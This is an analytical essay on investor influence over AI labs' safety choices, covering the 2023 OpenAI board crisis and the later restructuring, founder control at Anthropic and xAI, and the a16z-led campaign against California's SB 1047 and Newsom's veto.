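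On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise required no sacrifice that day, and Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow the general pace of development only if the rest of the industry does. Even founders with a majority of the votes may therefore follow their competitors.

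### Influence without votes

Founders can also listen to investors who can't outvote them. A founder who values a small shareholder's introductions or its access to the White House may take its advice on other subjects. Share registers and charters show that investors can't compel the labs, but they don't record such conversations, so they rule out only the most direct kind of influence.

The documents don't prove that founders or trustees would use their powers either. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, with something to lose by failing to act. They regard a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Frazier saw no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The trustees influence that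 decision mostly through the directors they choose.

Founders who can ignore accelerationist investors can also ignore cautious ones. A pension fund that wanted xAI to do more safety testing would face the same 82% as a venture firm that wanted less. Strong founder control makes a lab's approach to safety depend less on who invests, but it leaves outsiders little recourse if the founders become careless.

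## Whether investors can overrule a board: OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's board is one of the few at an AI lab to have used its power against a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman without asking any investor. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. The case forced directors and executives to testify under oath, but few of the witnesses were neutral. Musk owned a competitor, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who moved against Altman and then changed sides, held OpenAI shares worth about $4 billion, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

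### A board designed to resist investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company, controlled by the non-profit's directors, to raise money. Investors bought a right to profits up to a fixed limit but could not vote on who the directors were. OpenAI's website advised them to think of the investment in the spirit of a donation. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman owned no shares, which reduced his influence over the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra.

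Reid Hoffman, a venture investor, sat on OpenAI's board for some years. He left in 2023, after co-founding Inflection, a rival lab. In messages from October 2022 that Heath quotes, Altman credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when nobody else would and helping to win its first deal with Microsoft.

Two directors besides Hoffman left that year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. He said a series of quick departures had created that majority, but could not remember who had left. If Hoffman was one of them, his conflict of interest as an investor helped make Altman's dismissal possible.

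Six directors remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The last four voted to dismiss Altman.

### Five days in November

On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, whom it had also removed as chairman, quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The announcement surprised Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Toner later testified that no investor or customer, including Microsoft, had contributed to the board's decision, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

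The directors fully explained their reasons for firing Altman only in court. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley confirmed six incidents that had counted against him. Three involved safety reviews that he had allegedly skipped or misreported, and another was his failure to tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She also said the board had grown more concerned because he was slow to add an AI safety expert to it.

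Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described the problem as Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the next board concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. These accounts are compatible if the directors mainly feared that they could not believe what Altman told them, about safety or anything else.

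By Saturday, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and other investors were working to reinstate Altman and replace the directors, and were already considering replacements, Mollman reported. Altman told investors that he would want a new board and governance structure, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. He was also discussing a new company that would hire OpenAI's staff. A source told CNBC that Sequoia was willing to support whatever he and Brockman chose, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. Vinod Khosla said publicly that he wanted Altman back but would support him in whatever he did next.

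Thrive had the most direct means of pressure because it was about to lead the sale of employees' shares. NDTV reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did. One leading investor was confident of removing the board by the end of the weekend, according to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*, a repost of a news report.

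The directors agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. Sutskever testified that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner told the court that making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI had been "an option worth considering".

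On Sunday the talks with Altman failed, and the board replaced Murati, who had been campaigning for his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear had argued a few months earlier that AI development should slow down a great deal. After two days of pressure from investors, the directors had chosen a chief executive who was publicly more cautious than Altman. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group.

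On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. Nadella told interviewers that he would seek changes to OpenAI's governance whatever happened, because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

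Shear also asked the directors for an explanation and threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return (Mollman 2023, *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO*). He was formally reinstated on 29 November, when a three-member board took over (Metz 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*). D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat.

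### Why the directors gave way

The investors' campaign started on the first weekend, and the board responded by appointing Shear. The directors gave in only after Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and nearly all of them had threatened to accept. This order suggests that the staff's threat to leave influenced the board more than the investors' demands did.

Sutskever testified that he withdrew his support for Altman's dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. When executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She had a legal argument, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the business. No one could have voted the directors out, but if they had held out, they might have been left in control of a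 company with few staff and an uncertain supply of computing power.

The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could hire hundreds of researchers at once and had the computers they needed. Text messages from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, show that the two sides had begun to estimate the cost of a mass move. Siegler, quoting The Information in the newsletter Spyglass, noted that paying employees for their equity would have cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the founders and early employees would have received far more than most.

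Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back even if they had no opinion about his honesty. Thrive was arranging a share sale worth about $1 billion, or around $1.3 million per employee on average, which would have given them cash within weeks. But most of their wealth was in the shares they kept, and it depended on OpenAI surviving.

Not everyone signed the letter for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sarkari Forms, which reposted a trial report, quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. Since some employees signed to avoid a worse outcome, the number of signatures doesn't show how many wanted faster development.

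The directors made their position worse by explaining almost nothing. Nadella testified that he never received a specific reason beyond the public statement, according to GeekWire. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the people involved. He also could not recall any director suggesting interviews with the colleagues he had named.

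Murati's complaints had helped to cause the dismissal, but she did not tell her team about them. Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" (The Verge, 2026). An account from a senior executive might have persuaded some of the staff and rescued the board's case.

The venture firms' separate contribution is hard to measure. Their offer to fund a new company gave Altman a second option, and Thrive's decision to hold back the share sale gave employees a reason to be angry with the board. Microsoft's offer alone could probably have drawn away nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The venture firms alone would have been less likely to do so in five days, because a new company would have needed computing power that it could not have bought so quickly.

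### Choosing the next board

Microsoft had no formal say in the choice of new directors, but Altman asked for its opinion. On 21 November he exchanged messages with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. GeekWire reported that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a venture investor with ties to Amazon, because Google and Amazon competed with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

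Microsoft did not get everything it asked for. Smith thought Summers was too unpredictable, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's return, although McCauley thought he wanted the old leadership back, according to People Matters, a business news site. Both could be true, because the directors could have known what the chief executive of OpenAI's main supplier preferred without a demand from him. At the trial, he said he had worried that employees would leave in large numbers, which The American Bazaar quoted him as calling "obviously bad for Microsoft".

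The new directors differed from the candidates the old board had considered. Before dismissing Altman, the old board had discussed four people who worked on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman helped deadlock those discussions and mostly proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. When a lawyer asked Nadella why none of his own candidates came from safety work, he answered that safety had not been the problem and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep the company from blowing up. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

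Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board, the only formal right that any investor gained from the crisis, and gave it up in July 2024. But the change in directors lasted. It mattered for safety because the board oversaw the chief executive, and the investors had helped to remove three directors who were willing to dismiss him.

### Conditions attached to the money

Investors can also make their next payment conditional. Musk's lawyers claimed in a filing, which Heath quotes, that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion for OpenAI in 2019, but the company invested $1 billion, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to commercialise its work. In 2022, the lawyers said, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded the team that took products to market.

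This account calls for caution because parties to a lawsuit select the documents that help them. If it is accurate, it is the clearest known case of an investor using its money to push OpenAI towards products. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models for its own software, which is enough to explain the condition, whatever its views on how fast AI should develop.

The limit on investors' profits was another source of pressure. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could earn up to $60 billion, six times its $10 billion investment, and the ceiling rose by 20% a year, enough to double in less than four years. Musk's lawyers calculated that the non-profit would receive only 2% of profits until outside investors had collected $261 billion in total. New investors nevertheless wanted the limit gone, because venture funds depend on rare, enormous gains, which a cap rules out.

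In October 2024, Thrive led a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI. Press reports said the investors bought convertible notes, loans that later turn into shares, and could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global also took part, but a16z is not known to have done so.

In the same round, OpenAI set its own condition, asking investors not to fund five competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and the search companies Perplexity and Glean. The idea was at least two years old. In the messages about Hoffman's rival lab, Altman had written that OpenAI now had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy OpenAI shares on those terms.

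A lab that can make such a request has some power over its investors. But the promise seems to have been weak, since Fidelity, MGX and Nvidia bought into OpenAI in that round and into xAI in December. Altman later testified that there was no general ban, but that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they took an active stake in a competitor. Losing that access could still matter to a venture firm, because it would have less chance to argue about a lab's plans if it could no longer see them.

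SoftBank attached the largest condition. It could withhold $10 billion, more than the whole October 2024 round, if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

These conditions pushed OpenAI to become a conventional company, and in December 2024 it proposed that its non-profit give up control. Musk, former employees and charities objected. Investors could not settle the matter, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

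SoftBank accepted the revised plan and had paid in full by the end of the year. Through their conditions, the investors had secured ordinary shares with no limit on profits, but they paid without getting a board that answered to shareholders.

Microsoft had more power to block the plan than any venture firm, because its 2019 agreement restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies negotiated for about a year and that their new agreement removed the restriction. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The commercial business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

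Microsoft received about 27% of the company, worth some $135 billion, which implies a total value of $500 billion. OpenAI stated that Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds. The Foundation received about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Unlike the shareholders of an ordinary company, they don't elect its directors. The Foundation does that, under terms that the two attorneys general accepted. The terms also add several rules on safety:

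- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board only as an observer.
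- OpenAI has to notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

On paper these terms are stricter than the 2023 arrangement, which did not specify when the board could stop a release. Their main weakness is that the two boards overlap. GeekWire listed eight Foundation directors in May 2026, including Altman. All except Kolter were expected to sit on the company's board too, so most of the people who would have to overrule the company also run it. The terms gave the Foundation a year to find at least one more director who sat only on its own board.

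The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Taylor said that the more OpenAI succeeds as a business, the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more it can give away. In the invented example of a delay that costs a lab $16 billion, an owner of 26% would lose about $4.2 billion. The rule that directors must ignore money in safety decisions is meant to counter this incentive, but nobody outside the boardroom can easily check whether they follow it.

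Fortune (2025) reported a different complaint, that the change could move profits meant for the public to venture investors, founders and employees. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said the non-profit had given up a great deal in both 2023 and 2025 without properly valuing what it received. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the non-profit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion. They disagreed about who got the money, and neither claimed that a different split would have made OpenAI test its models more carefully.

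Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring and order $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Because the case failed on timing, the verdict did not settle whether investors had led OpenAI away from its mission.

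### Whether accelerationist investors acted differently

The table sets the public stance of OpenAI's main investors in November 2023 beside their reported actions.

| Investor | Public stance on the pace of AI | Reported action after the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Strategic investor that sold AI products | Campaigned for Altman's return; offered him and the staff jobs; commented on new directors |
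| Thrive | Silent | Campaigned for his return; held back money for the staff share sale |
| Tiger Global | Silent | Joined the campaign |
| Sequoia | Silent | Ready to back Altman at OpenAI or elsewhere |
| Khosla Ventures | Mildly techno-optimist | Publicly supported his return or his next company |
| a16z | Openly accelerationist | No reported part in the campaign |

The firms that did the most had said little or nothing about how fast AI should develop. The one openly accelerationist shareholder does not appear in press accounts of the campaign, although it may have helped in private. It had bought its shares in a sale earlier that year and probably had little influence over the board. Thrive led the 2024 funding round, which made the money conditional on restructuring. SoftBank was the closest to an enthusiast among the investors who set conditions. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, says he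 wants to bring about superintelligence, but its terms were similar to those of Thrive's round.

Investors' beliefs showed most clearly in an opinion article that week, in which Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism for setting back the benefits of AI. His argument resembled Andreessen's complaint about people who slow technology down. But Sequoia acted the same way as Khosla without giving any such reason, so his beliefs do not seem to have changed his actions.

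A committed accelerationist also had some reason to hesitate over Altman, who in May 2023 had asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models, a kind of rule Andreessen opposed. An investor who cared about returns had a simpler choice, because Altman's departure threatened to destroy the company's value within days. By April 2026 some OpenAI shareholders had begun to question Altman in private, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026). A few weeks later, the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue.

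## The campaign against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

In 2024 a16z campaigned against Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have applied to every large lab and addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a new model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Wiener defended the bill that July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), where he wrote that no publicly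 released model had used that much computing.

The bill dealt with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could easily have found elsewhere did not.

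Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that described its tests. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it with any secrets removed. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported problems to the state.

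The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages.

Wiener argued that the large labs had already promised the White House they would run such tests. The bill would have made those promises binding, in case a company changed its leadership or came under pressure from competitors.

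### How lawmakers changed it

Early drafts also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little it cost. Lawmakers replaced that test with the $100 million minimum, which appeared in the 3 July text (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Zvi Mowshowitz considered the change a severe weakening of the bill (*SB 1047 Is Weakened*).

The largest changes to the bill came on 15 August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The table compares the final text with the versions a16z attacked that summer. For those earlier versions, it uses the June summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) and the passages a16z quoted.

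| Provision | Summer 2024 texts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Yearly compliance document | Certificate signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without the perjury clause |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
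| Fine-tuning a covered model | Creates duties from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, but only if it also costs over $10 million |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers. The exceptions were the earlier start for audits and a new requirement to publish safety plans, which developers would previously have sent to the regulator.

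### a16z's campaign

a16z set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which gave Californians a form letter to send to their legislators and told them the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Garry Tan's Y Combinator organised a letter from dozens of founders. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies against a plan by the market leaders, although both owned stakes in OpenAI.

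*What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) gives the fullest account of what a16z wanted instead of the bill. In it, Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that the law should punish people who misuse AI. He called the safety concerns behind the bill largely science fiction and asked listeners to call their Assembly members. Andreessen had made the same argument a year earlier.

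Midha also said the bill had blindsided founders and investors. Wiener had published an outline of it nine months earlier, and he wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had asked for comments in 2023. He conceded that a16z had joined the discussion later. By July neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

a16z also tried to influence Governor Newsom. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill.

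Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. She did not mention that a16z had invested in her start-up, which was worth $1 billion. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and the members' letter when she announced her opposition. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. An objection that a16z had been promoting thus reached the governor through people with more standing than a venture firm. Li may have reached her view independently, since university researchers depend on open models, but readers who did not know about the investment could not take it into account.

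### Whether the bill covered start-ups

Wiener accused both firms of inaccuracy in a letter of 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. That letter was more careful than the website or the podcast, and it is the best source for assessing the firm's case.

Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing the many that had raised that much from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing for a single model, and a company that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff and usually trains several models. Midha had complained that nobody knew whether salaries and data counted towards the threshold, but the amendment he was discussing counted only the market price of the computing.

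Wiener, in turn, understated the bill's reach when he wrote that start-ups were not covered. The bill had no exemption for young companies, as a16z pointed out. A start-up with as much money as Thinking Machines Lab raised a year later could have trained a covered model.

a16z's letter also contained a plain error. It said that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, and only if the original model was itself covered. The three models a16z counted were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4. Their makers had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10²⁶, and none of the three reached it.

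### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a lab spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes it for anyone to download. The bill would have covered this model. A start-up downloads it and spends $500,000 training it to answer legal questions. At the lab's cost per operation, the start-up has used about 6.7 × 10²³ operations, one forty-fifth of the amount that would have made it a developer under the bill.

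a16z claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. It relied on the definition of "covered model derivative", which had no lower limit. But the bill placed its duties on developers, and changing a copy did not make someone a developer unless the fine-tuning was large enough. The law-advice start-up would have had no safety plan to write and no auditor to pay.

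The next table shows how the result changes with the start-up's budget. In the last row, the price of computing has fallen by three quarters since the lab trained its model.

| Spent on fine-tuning | Operations | A developer under the July text? | A developer under the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 6.7 × 10²³ | No | No |
| $15 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| $30 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
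| $6 million, after prices fall | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The last row shows where a16z had a point. A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, and the July text had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The $10 million minimum added later solved this, and no state agency could have lowered it.

The amendment introduced a drafting error. Read literally, the final text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The law-advice model would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original lab could have argued that its duties did not extend to that model. The drafters very probably did not intend this result.

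### Prison, shutdown and vague words

Founders said in the Y Combinator letter that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. This was false, because perjury requires knowingly making an untrue statement, and a wrong forecast would not have been enough. Midha similarly said that no rational founder would risk jail time to advance the field.

Ramaswamy made a better argument against the perjury clause. He accepted that perjury must be wilful, but he objected that officers would have to swear to estimates of unlikely events and might list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. Such lists are a real problem in financial disclosure, and he cited research on it. Wiener removed the clause two weeks later, and the yearly statement then came under existing California law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

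Wiener and a16z disagreed about whether the bill's shutdown rule applied to open models, and both could cite the text. Wiener said the rule had never applied to models outside a developer's control. a16z replied that the words "controlled by a developer" followed only the mention of derivatives, so developers had to be able to shut down a covered model wherever it was. That reading was grammatically correct, but the bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the rule already excluded copies on other people's computers. The final text settled the dispute by putting "controlled by a developer" after the mentions of both covered models and derivatives.

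a16z was on firmer ground about the risk of publishing a model at all. A developer had to take care that derivatives, including those other people made, did not pose an unreasonable risk. Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its safeguards. A lab whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have had to keep it closed. That is a real limit on open release, and for the bill's supporters it was much of the purpose. It was far from the ban on open-source AI that opponents described, since it depended on a model being dangerous.

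The complaint about vagueness was partly fair. The July text required "reasonable assurance" and clarified only that this did not mean certainty. This clarification contradicts Midha's claim to listeners that developers would need to prove their models "can't possibly" be used to cause the listed harms. The August amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied to accidents, and listed factors for courts to consider, such as how a developer's plan compared with those of similar companies. Some uncertainty was unavoidable because researchers had no agreed test for whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

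Other parts of a16z's letter were weaker. Ramaswamy argued that the definition of AI might cover ordinary tools, but almost no ordinary tool costs $100 million to train. He warned that competitors could obtain secret safety documents through public records requests, but the final text exempted those documents. He also argued that courts would not apply the law to developers outside California, so companies would leave. Wiener believed it would apply to anyone doing business in the state, though this was not in the text. If a16z was right about the law's reach, the bill would have burdened trade between states less than the firm claimed when it called the bill unconstitutional.

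Wiener also made at least one significant mistake, writing that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the June text, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a court order, and a fine did not require such a threat. The final text still allowed fines for harm well short of a catastrophe.

a16z did not drop its opposition after 15 August, although the amendments had met several of its objections. This fits Midha's view that developers should have no liability for their models, which no amendment could have satisfied. It also fits the simpler explanation that the firm preferred no cost to a small one.

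### Who took which side

The large companies mostly opposed the bill. A July committee analysis cited by Transformer listed Google as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill, Meta as having concerns and IBM as opposed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the final version. Andreessen sat on Meta's board and his firm, a16z, owned part of OpenAI, so the firm had a channel of influence at both companies. It had none at Google or IBM, which also opposed the bill. The cost of complying is enough to explain all four companies' positions, regardless of anyone's beliefs.

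These positions also count against the bootlegger theory that Andreessen applied to AI regulation. If the bill had protected the largest labs from competition, most of them should have welcomed it. They may have misjudged their interests, or disliked the liability more than they valued the protection, but a16z was claiming that the bill would benefit companies that opposed it.

Anthropic became more favourable to the bill during the summer. In a June podcast, Dario Amodei said that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). On 23 July the company wrote that it could support the bill if lawmakers held developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The August amendments partly met this request. Amodei then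 told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, had thus helped to weaken the bill and did not plainly endorse it.

Elon Musk, xAI's owner, backed SB 1047, writing in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. a16z, which campaigned against the bill, had invested in xAI a few months earlier. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, was an adviser to xAI. Musk has worried about AI for many years, though he also had reason to welcome rules that would bind OpenAI, his main rival. Whatever his motive, having an accelerationist shareholder had no visible effect on xAI's position, as one would expect if founders hold the power.

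Lovely reports that more than a hundred AI researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill, though three of these companies opposed it. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, while Google Brain founder Andrew Ng and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, agreed with making developers more accountable but thought the drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers.

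Investors with quite different beliefs also opposed the bill, including Reid Hoffman and Tan, who are both more open to regulation than Andreessen. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. If he was right, a16z's accelerationism may explain how loudly the firm campaigned better than it explains why the firm opposed the bill.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

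The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, so the decision was effectively Newsom's.

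In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill ignored whether a company was using its AI in a high-risk setting or for something basic. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

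Almost none of a16z's main claims appear in Newsom's veto message. He did not mention start-ups, perjury, shutdown or open-source models. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California might well need to act alone. His call for attention to how companies use AI does resemble Midha's call to regulate misuse. Midha had also predicted that cheap models would soon match expensive ones. He concluded that the state should leave all models alone, whereas Newsom implied that it might need to watch the small ones too.

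Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, does not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Opponents had complained that the bill might reach small models, and supporters had promised that it would not, so nobody was asking for stricter rules on them. Still, it was reasonable to object that the bill left out small models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, and said its final training run cost under $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. Newsom could have asked for a broader bill to close that gap, but his veto left models of every size without the rules.

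Newsom had given a different reason less than two weeks earlier, when he said on stage at a Salesforce conference that he worried the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. That was one of a16z's central arguments, and his use of it is the best evidence that the campaign reached him. Other opponents were making the same argument, so it doesn't show who persuaded him.

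The blog's account comes from supporters of the bill, who had every reason to blame a16z. They describe its campaign as the most public and the most dishonest, but they think the firm was only one of several major players and perhaps not the most powerful. They put more weight on Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor who had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and donated $200,000 to that effort, and they also name Hoffman and Tan. Their account of Newsom's motives is a guess by the losing side, but the views of Pelosi, OpenAI, Google and a major donor gave him plenty of reasons to veto the bill without a16z. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents business generally, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber (2024)).

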